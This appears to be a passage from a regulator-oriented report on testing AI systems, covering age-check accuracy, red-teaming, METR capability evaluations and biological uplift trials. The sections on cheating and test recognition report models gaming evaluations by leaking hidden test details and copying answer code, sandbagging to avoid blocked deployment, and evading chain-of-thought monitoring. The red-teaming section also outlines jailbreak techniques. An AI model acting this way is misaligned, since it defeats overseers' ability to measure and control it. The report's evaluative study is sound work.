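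An age check's measured error rate also depends on the ages of the people it is tested on. An algorithm from the developer ROC passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 10.3% of 17-year-olds. Its overall error rate would be 2.8% if nine in ten test subjects were 14 and the rest 17, but 9.5% if the proportions were reversed. A company could therefore make a check look much better by testing it mainly on younger children.

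Differences between groups can be large even when the overall result is good. Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. An algorithm from Innovatrics had the second-lowest average error for young adults on these photographs. Yet it passed 17% (±4 points) of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 2% of boys from the same region and 1.4% of girls born in East Asia. Most algorithms passed more girls than boys. A website that uses such an algorithm to keep children safe therefore protects some of them much less well than others.

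The software is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, gaps between groups had narrowed and the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one point. The article doesn't give the ages that figure covers, so the figure can't safely be compared with the earlier 1.9%.

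### Australia's trial

Australia tested a wider range of products before enforcing its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. It was run by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body. The Scheme's volume on age estimation, *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), covers 13 vendors and at least 27,457 facial image tests (its key statistics also give the total as 28,514). The testers used laboratory work, trials in schools, mystery shopping and interviews with vendors.

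The best systems in the Australian trial had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, whereas the best NIST result for 18- to 24-year-olds was 1.9 years. NIST found that age estimation is more accurate for children than for adults, so the Australian trial, which included schools, would tend to produce smaller errors even if its entrants were no better.

The Age Check Certification Scheme also reported that most systems had a true positive rate of at least 92% at the 18 threshold when the estimated age was 19 or more. This is the share of adults the system accepts, so a regulator would still need to know how many children it accepted. The testers called it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without either a margin of error or a buffer and a second method.

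The evidence on fairness is disputed. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* quotes the trial's conclusion that there was "no significant evidence" of systemic disparity across skin tone groups. It also describes a Guardian analysis of the trial's data, which found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or South-East Asian background. Both findings could be true, because people with the same skin tone can have very different ancestry. But according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation*, the trial report also acknowledged more false positives for users with darker skin, which is harder to reconcile with its headline conclusion. The report's estimation volume also lists the shortage of Indigenous people in training data as a continuing problem.

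### Cheating and enforcement

Hanaoka and colleagues left out disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the camera, so their error rates apply to people who aren't cheating. The Australian trial did look at security, and its headline finding on age estimation was that vendors were "actively mitigating" threats such as spoofing, where someone shows the camera a false face, and injection attacks, where someone feeds false images directly into the software. A regulator would also want to know how often these attacks succeed, which that finding doesn't cover.

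Children can also avoid the camera altogether. In its *Response to Ofcom's proposed Plan of Work for 2026* (2026), the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, lists stolen credit cards, shared devices and AI-generated documents among the ways round an age check. Ofcom expects companies to deal with the methods that children can easily use, and not to point users towards a virtual private network (VPN) that would hide their location. It doesn't require companies to stop every method.

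In its proposed plan for 2026–27, which FIPR quotes, Ofcom said it would monitor the 100 biggest pornography sites and act where checks weren't effective enough. Xgroovy was fined £700,000 in September for weak checks. At X, Ofcom found that accounts without any confirmed age could sometimes see pornography, which is a more basic fault than an inaccurate age estimate. Staff can find a fault like that with a few test accounts and no knowledge of machine learning.

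Checking a claimed error rate takes far more work. If Ofcom asked 100 volunteers aged 17 to try a site's face check and none passed, the true pass rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for missed content. To support a claim of 0.4%, Ofcom would need about 750 volunteers and no passes. Regulators will therefore usually depend on tests like NIST's for the error rate, and use their own small tests to look for faults in how a site has set up its check.

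Australia's age limit of 16 is harder to enforce with face estimation than a limit of 18. With the hypothetical system described above, a challenge age of 23 would let through about 0.4% of 15-year-olds but send 99% of 16-year-olds to a second check. That check may be hard for 16-year-olds to complete, because they are too young for a credit card and many have no driving licence. So eSafety has to judge both whether a platform keeps younger children out and whether teenagers who are old enough have a practical way to prove their age.

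### Who tests the criteria?

FIPR wants a periodic, independent audit of Ofcom's criteria and how well they work in practice. It asks whether a check counts as effective because it met the accuracy criterion in the vendor's own laboratory or because it keeps children out. It also asks whether the assessment covers how often users get round the check.

Ofcom gave its general reasons for the criteria when it first published them in January 2025, before FIPR's criticism. *Age assurance and children's access* called the approach "flexible, tech-neutral and future-proof". Flexibility is a reason to avoid a fixed pass mark, which could go out of date as the software improves, but it doesn't explain why companies can choose their own test subjects. The ROC figures show how much that choice can change the result. Ofcom could publish a standard mix of ages and groups for testing and still leave companies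 free to choose their technology.

Ofcom also proposed studying how age checks affect visits to adult sites and how many users circumvent them. This would answer part of FIPR's question about results, but it wouldn't be an independent audit because Ofcom would be assessing the effects of its own criteria.

### How close this comes to evaluating an AI model

Testing age checks is probably the closest content regulators come to evaluating machine learning. It involves a defined test set, error rates, a threshold, unequal errors between groups, and people who try to evade the system. The skills all apply to questioning the error rates of a chatbot's classifiers, once a specialist has decided which answers are dangerous. Only the procedure applies to testing what a frontier model can do, because age checks are unusually easy to test.

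Testers can compare an age estimate with the subject's date of birth, so they don't need an expert to tell them that 26 is wrong for a 17-year-old. No comparable record shows whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. An age check also does only one thing, so NIST could run the same photographs through 33 algorithms and compare the results. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its evaluators have to decide which abilities to look for.

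Face software processes a test photograph exactly as it does a customer's, while some frontier models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. The company that makes the software can still tune an algorithm to do well in NIST's tests. Hanaoka and colleagues describe the algorithms submitted to NIST as prototypes that may not be available as finished products. Before relying on a NIST score, a regulator should therefore check that the website runs the version NIST tested, with the same challenge age.

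## Testing what a frontier model can do

Content regulators already know one way to test an AI model. They red-team it by sending it requests it should refuse and counting how many it fulfills. A capability evaluation is meant to measure what the model could do without restrictions, and running one requires engineers more than content reviewers.

### Red-teaming a chatbot

Ofcom's discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) divides red teaming into four stages: planning the exercise, attacking the model, analysing the results and acting on them. Ofcom illustrates them with a fictional social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot and is worried about content promoting eating disorders.

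The service brings in a specialist in eating disorders and agrees on a definition, with examples of what does and doesn't meet it. The team then invents users, including a child who comes across the content by accident while asking about exercise and someone with an eating disorder who searches for code words. The team writes prompts for these users by hand, using known attack techniques such as asking the chatbot to play a role or telling it to begin its answer by agreeing. A language model rewords these into 10,000 prompts. Classifiers check the responses, and the team finds that the chatbot is especially prone to producing distressing images and especially vulnerable to role play. The service adds filters and delays the launch until they work.

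Ofcom estimated that this exercise would take 143 working days of staff time from a team of 12. An AI specialist would supply 38 of those days, a specialist in the harm 33, and technologists the other 72, mostly to run the prompts.

Red-teamers don't always need to know how a model works. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its AI features. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

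### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks that produced the specified harm / all attacks

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 prompts (the number is invented) produced eating-disorder content, a rate of 4%. If 2,000 of the prompts used role play and 240 of those produced such content, the rate is 12% for role play and 2% for the other prompts, so the service can work on role play first.

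Comparing one red-teaming exercise with another is hard. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Two rates can be compared only if they measure comparable things and measure them accurately. A reader has to know what counted as success, which requests the attackers chose and how many times they could try each one. If each attempt at a request has a 5% chance of working, a team that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 5%. A team that tries each request 20 times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report about 64% for the same model (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming independent attempts).

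The labels may also be wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of attacks will have a measured rate of 3.9%, and a model that gives them to 2% will have a measured rate of 4.7%. The measured rate rises by only about a fifth when the true rate doubles.

Even an accurate rate of forbidden output doesn't measure how capable a model is. Suppose people ask two models for malware. The first complies with 80% of requests, but only 2% of the programs it writes work. The second has good safeguards and complies with only 1% of requests, but 70% of its programs work. The first model looks worse whether we count how often it complies or how often a request yields a working program (1.6% of requests, compared with 0.7% for the second). But if someone removed the second model's safeguards, it would be far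 more dangerous than the first.

Some red teams record part of this difference. ActiveFence, a company that tests models for harmful content, has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from irrelevant answers and from answers in which the model didn't recognise the request. All three would count as safe on a simple scale, but only a refusal shows that a safeguard worked.

### The steps of a capability evaluation

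In 2024 METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm on its own. It was designed for a small team to complete in about a month with a few million dollars (METR, 2024). The table applies a similar procedure to an invented case.

| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| State the threat | A fraudster who can't program uses an AI agent to build and run fake bank websites |
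| Choose tasks | 40 tasks on a closed test network, such as building a convincing login page |
| Establish a human baseline | Web developers attempt the same tasks, typically taking two hours each |
| Elicit | Engineers give the agent tools and improve its instructions, using ten of the tasks for practice |
| Run repeatedly | The agent makes six attempts at each of the other 30 tasks |
| Score | A program checks whether each site works |
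| Inspect transcripts | Engineers read the failures and any suspicious successes |
| Report uncertainty | The agent succeeds in 30% of runs, with a 95% interval of 17% to 43% |
| Say what result would change a decision | The developer has agreed to delay release if the interval reaches 40%, so it delays |

If testers don't state the threat they are testing for, they are likely to call the model safe without saying from what. METR's protocol covers AI systems that can complete substantial harmful tasks without people slowing them down. METR warned that the protocol would miss other dangers, including a model that helps someone create a pandemic by giving advice. METR later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and judged it low-risk for automated AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. The judgement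 applies to those two threats and shouldn't be quoted as evidence about weapons.

The tasks have to include some that the model fails, or the testers can't tell where its ability ends. They should also resemble the threat, which is difficult because automatic scoring works best on tidy tasks with a clear right answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them. METR acknowledges that none of the tasks in its original study involved working or competing with other agents, and that very few punished mistakes. Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google that he says show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work. Overestimating a dangerous ability is usually safer than underestimating it, but it could lead a regulator to demand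 expensive safeguards against something the model can't do.

METR has tried to close this gap. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

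Developers can also train on tasks like those in the test, whether or not they mean to improve their scores. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, areas developers already work hard on. A model that does well on familiar types of task and badly on new ones may have had this kind of training.

A human baseline shows how hard the tasks are. METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For three people who took one, two and four hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the contractors lack the background knowledge an employee would have. Leaving out those who failed shortens the times, since they might have needed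 much longer. Witkin also objects that the sample is very small and drawn from METR's peers. A baseline that changes substantially when different people attempt the task is a warning sign.

Some tasks have no practical baseline. For another test, METR needed to know how much human work it takes to speed up the training of a small language model by 1%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public speed contest and had an AI model estimate the effort behind past improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours, but METR called the figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and counting only the successful improvements would have left that time out.

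### Bringing out the model's best performance

Elicitation begins with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR tries out scaffolds and fixes faults on a small set of practice tasks, which it keeps separate from the test tasks so that the adjustments don't just fit the test. In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score, in which case elicitation isn't finished.

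Transcripts often show signs of poor elicitation, such as a broken tool or an agent that misunderstood how to submit its answer or ran out of computing budget. METR recommended a budget for each task worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. A refusal can also look like inability if the scorer records it as a failure. Testers therefore want a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for this reason.

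METR runs each task six times in its time-horizon tests, or about 1,000 runs in total, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment fails and some tasks turn out to need repair. One run per task would be faster, but METR has seen large differences between runs even with the same agent and instructions.

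An automatic scorer can reject a good answer because of its format, or accept one that the agent copied from a file it wasn't supposed to see. Under METR's protocol, testers read the transcript of every run that fell short of full marks to find out why. For its time-horizon tests, METR also looks for cheating with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs. Better results on hard tasks than on easy ones also suggest a fault. In the speed contest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made improvements, but careful checking showed that these were random noise.

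### Time horizons

METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks that METR predicts it will complete successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for ten hours.

To find it, METR fits a curve relating success to human time. In simplified form:

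log-odds of success = b × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose H is 10 hours and b is 0.6. For a two-hour task, the log-odds are 0.6 × log₂(5), or about 1.39, which is an 80% chance of success. For a 10-hour task, the log-odds are zero, which is a 50% chance, and for a 50-hour task the chance is 20%. A user who needed the work to succeed 80% of the time could rely on this model only for tasks of up to two hours.

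The time-horizon estimate becomes very uncertain once a model can do most of the tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to the forum post on gaming METR's test, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the models available at the time, so one or two more successes could raise the estimate considerably. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at that time.

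A time horizon doesn't show by itself whether a model is safe to release. Somebody also has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and estimate how likely a model with a given score is to cause one and how much better elicitation might raise the score. In 2024 METR was willing to defend only a very cautious limit, which was that a model with a horizon below one hour, on an earlier version of the measure, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Leading models are now far beyond one hour, so that limit can't justify releasing them. METR also warned that developers who change a test after a model crosses the threshold will be under pressure to make the new test easier to pass. The decision rule should therefore be in writing before the first run, even though it comes last in the table.

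### Ten failures in a row

If an agent attempts a dangerous task ten times and fails every time, that is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

If the true success rate is p, the chance that one run fails is 1 − p, and the chance that ten independent runs all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. With a true rate of 10%, this is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so ten failures would be quite ordinary. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, testers commonly look for the p at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

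(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A model that succeeds about one time in four could still fail all ten runs.

More runs lower the bound, as the table shows. The last column gives the bound if one run succeeds.

| Runs | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
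| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Going from 10 runs to 100 lowers the bound by 23 percentage points, while another 200 runs lower it by only two more. Whether those 200 runs are worth the money depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone who makes ten attempts with a 26% success rate has a 95% chance of at least one success, about the same as someone who makes 100 attempts with a 3% rate. As a rough guide, testers who want to rule out a likely success need at least as many runs as the number of attempts the attacker can make. This assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

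The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent attempts at the same task, so its result applies only to that task. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Sixty runs of one task could therefore produce a very different success rate from six runs of each of ten tasks.

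Running a test more times does not correct a mistake in its set-up. If an agent failed all 1,000 runs because its browser was broken, the results would put an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate, but that bound would not apply to the same agent with a working browser. A tester should read the transcripts of some of the first ten runs before paying for more.

Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. METR's protocol allows them to repeat all the tasks if the interval still includes the threshold, but it requires a statistical correction for stopping early. Without one, a team that checked the result after every batch and stopped as soon as it looked reassuring would clear too many models. If the interval still includes the threshold and testers can't do more runs, they should treat the model as above it.

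### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR ran its time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

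The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

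How to treat a stolen answer depends partly on the threat. It is a failure if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do honest programming work, but evidence of a relevant ability if the evaluator is worried about a model that breaks through technical controls. About two weeks after METR's post, GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under assessment. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on outside evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal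 oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. A content regulator would normally welcome a fall in detected violations, but with a model that can reason about its monitors, the regulator would also have to check whether detection had got worse.

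### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this ability had increased during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. That part used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and was meant to improve o3's capabilities.

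Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed this up with alignment evaluations in a March 2026 post for OpenAI. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. During the training, the share of these tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but the model reasoned more on both kinds of test about how someone might be grading or watching it.

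In one experiment, researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would stop its deployment, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. The share of samples in which the model misbehaved rose from 1.7% to 10.8% between the end of capability training and the release of o3. Testers therefore have to check for sandbagging, which makes a score too low, as well as cheating, which makes it too high.

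Evaluators can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose by reading its written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The method works only if the model writes down what affects its answer. In a test that gave o3 a motive to falsify records, later training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and monitors from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

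Later studies reach different conclusions about how much this awareness matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them. When Apollo and OpenAI added or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour changed. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar with open-weight models in 2026 and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results could be correct.

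Models may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe of six models' internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt. Guessing at random would get 0.5, so 0.7 is far from perfect. The result doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

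Evaluation awareness is already a problem for evaluators. Ivanov, quoting the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Apollo cited the model's evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such awareness a blind spot of every test that relies on behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading checks on its chain of thought in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but the findings don't establish this.

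A chatbot that refuses every obviously artificial request may still answer a real user. So far, the evidence that artificial requests make results unreliable is stronger for tests of what a model is willing to do than for tests of what it can do. Red-teaming, the method content regulators know best, measures willingness, so it could be more affected than tests of ability.

### Risk and outputs

Experienced content moderators tend to look for risk in a model's outputs. This habit is reasonable for posts and pictures, which usually do harm when people see them. But with a frontier model, it leads people to read a sample of answers, find nothing that breaks the rules, and conclude that the model is low-risk.

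That conclusion can be wrong in several ways. The model may have refused because of a safeguard that somebody later removes. Its answers may be harmless individually but together amount to an attack, as in the GTG-1002 case. An agent can also do damage without giving anyone a forbidden answer, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an alarming answer may give the user little or no uplift.

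A content specialist can reasonably reply that people who misuse a model over the internet get only its outputs, so an ability they can't reach doesn't help them. A capable model with strong safeguards is safer for the public than a slightly weaker one that answers everybody. In that situation, attack success rate measures something close to what matters, provided that somebody has checked whether the answers work.

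The reply is sound as long as the safeguards hold and the developer controls the model. It fails if the weights are public, because people can remove the safety filters from open models fairly easily, according to Ofcom's paper. It also fails if someone steals the weights, or if the danger comes from the model's own actions inside the company. Even for a hosted model, the developer needs a capability evaluation to decide how strong the safeguards have to be. For example, a 1% attack success rate might be tolerable if even the model's best advice is useless, but unacceptable if the advice works.

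### Which parts a content regulator could staff

Red-teaming skills carry over in full for harms that content regulators already handle, such as self-harm, hate speech and fraud. Staff know how to define the harm, imagine the people involved, write realistic prompts and judge the answers. They would need a briefing on current attack techniques, which change quickly, and help from technologists to send prompts in bulk. For weapons and serious cyber attacks, only the procedure carries over, as is also the case with classifying answers.

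Trust-and-safety skills transfer less well to capability evaluation. They don't carry over at all to building tasks, eliciting the model's capabilities or reading an agent's technical transcripts. A moderator could follow METR's instructions exactly and still not see that an agent had failed because of a faulty tool, or had passed by reading the answer key. These steps require software engineers and machine-learning researchers, often with help from an expert in the threat being tested.

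Trust-and-safety experience carries over to the statistical steps. Someone who has tested age checks already knows why a small sample with no failures proves little and why the choice of test subjects changes the result. They could calculate the upper bound for ten runs after a short briefing, but would need an engineer to judge whether the runs were a fair test.

A supervisor who knows this much can question a developer's report usefully. The supervisor can ask which threat the test covered, whether the testers had a version of the model that didn't refuse, how many runs the testers made and who read the transcripts. The supervisor can also ask when the company wrote down its threshold and request the results with cheating scored each way, as METR gave them for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2025) describes contributing to two standards that could help regulators choose such questions. STREAM sets out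 what companies should disclose about their evaluations and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

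## Judging biological risk

Specialists judge how much biological danger a model adds by building a biological threat assessment, a threat model of people who might try to cause mass harm with a pathogen or toxin. Its form will be familiar to anyone who has read a platform's risk assessment, but filling it in requires experience working with pathogens.

### Actors, stages and obstacles

The assessment starts with the kinds of people who might try, because different things hold them back. The table is a simplified version.

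| Actor | What usually holds them back | Help that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| One person with no scientific training | Almost every stage, especially practical laboratory work | Patient teaching over many weeks |
| A small group with some scientific training | Lack of experience, and the risk of attracting attention | Finding out why an experiment failed |
| A well-funded team with experienced biologists | The shortage of top specialists, if the team wants something new | Original ideas and sound scientific judgement |
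| A state programme | Often a political decision, or fear of discovery | Faster research |

The specialists then divide the path from intention to harm into broad stages. An attacker has to want to cause harm, make a plan, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. For each kind of actor, the specialists estimate which stage stops most attempts.

Suppose that a small group has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, a 50% chance of getting what it needs, a 2% chance of producing the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it as intended (the numbers are invented). Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.4%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance to only 0.5%, while one that raised the chance of production from 2% to 10% would raise it to 2%. A chatbot's dull advice on fixing a failed experiment may therefore matter more than an alarming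 plan.

An estimate of each person's chance of success leaves out how many people try. If a model makes the work look manageable, more people may start, and the total risk can rise even if each person's chance stays the same. Police and intelligence agencies know most about who wants to cause biological harm, so a developer probably can't do this part of the assessment alone.

### Laboratory skill

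Much of what a biologist knows is tacit, meaning it is learned through practice and hard to write down. Examples include keeping a sample free of contamination and seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. In the 1970s, Harry Collins, whose distinction between kinds of expertise this report uses, studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that nobody had succeeded using written sources alone.

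A text test can show whether a model correctly answers a question about contamination, but not whether the person asking would then keep a sample clean. This limitation matters most for beginners, who may not notice that something has gone wrong or know what to ask next.

### What each kind of evidence can show

SecureBio's evaluators have been moving beyond testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Methods that come closer to measuring that expansion usually cost more.

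| Evidence | Main cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Experts write the questions once, then each run needs only computing | Whether the model knows the subject | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Days of work by scarce specialists | Whether the advice is sound and complete | How a beginner would get on |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Months of work, a laboratory and a large number of participants | Whether people do better in practice | What newer models would add |
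| Tests of specialised biological models | Computing and unpublished measurements, sometimes followed by laboratory work | Whether a model can predict or design biological molecules | Whether anyone could make and use the design |

Question sets are most useful when a model does badly on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images. The experts who took the test averaged 0.221. A score well below theirs would have been somewhat reassuring, but a score this high can't show whether the model would help in a laboratory.

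Some trials involve no laboratory work. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) lists one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute found no human uplift trial from any of the six other developers it checked. Trials like this are fairly quick, but they measure only planning, which may not be the stage at which people fail.

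Specialised biological models learn from data such as protein structures or gene sequences, and many don't produce ordinary text. Not all of them are worrying. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concentrates on tools that help design or engineer biological material, plan experiments or build further tools, and gives less attention to those used for harmless classification or quality control. An AI agent could run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it, so testing the agent and the tool separately may understate what they can do together.

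Developers also have evidence from how people use their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show that people attempt biological misuse, but they don't show how many attempts would have succeeded.

### A trial in a laboratory

The strongest public evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without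 safety classifiers.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

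The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group managed this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore be anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

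The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

The models often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies for DNA assembly. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though the researchers had expected this task to be harder because people usually learn it from a mentor.

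Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a post-hoc (unplanned) analysis. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval includes no benefit, and an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one.

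### What the trial could not detect

The trial was too small for success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% to show that AI doesn't help novices. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Groups of 75 would have been large enough at those rates, but far fewer people succeeded.

Suppose the true rates are 6% without a model and 12% with one, so that the model doubles a novice's chance. The researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and use the conventional two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

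n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.06)²

n = 7.84 × 0.162 / 0.0036 ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next part measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last is the squared difference between the rates. The same formula gives these group sizes for other effects:

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
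|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | about 1,200 |
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 6% | 18% | about 110 |
| 6% | 24% | about 60 |

With about 76 people in each group, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is between a tripling and a quadrupling. Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation for a test for improvement only, which needs fewer people. They estimated a roughly 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12% success.

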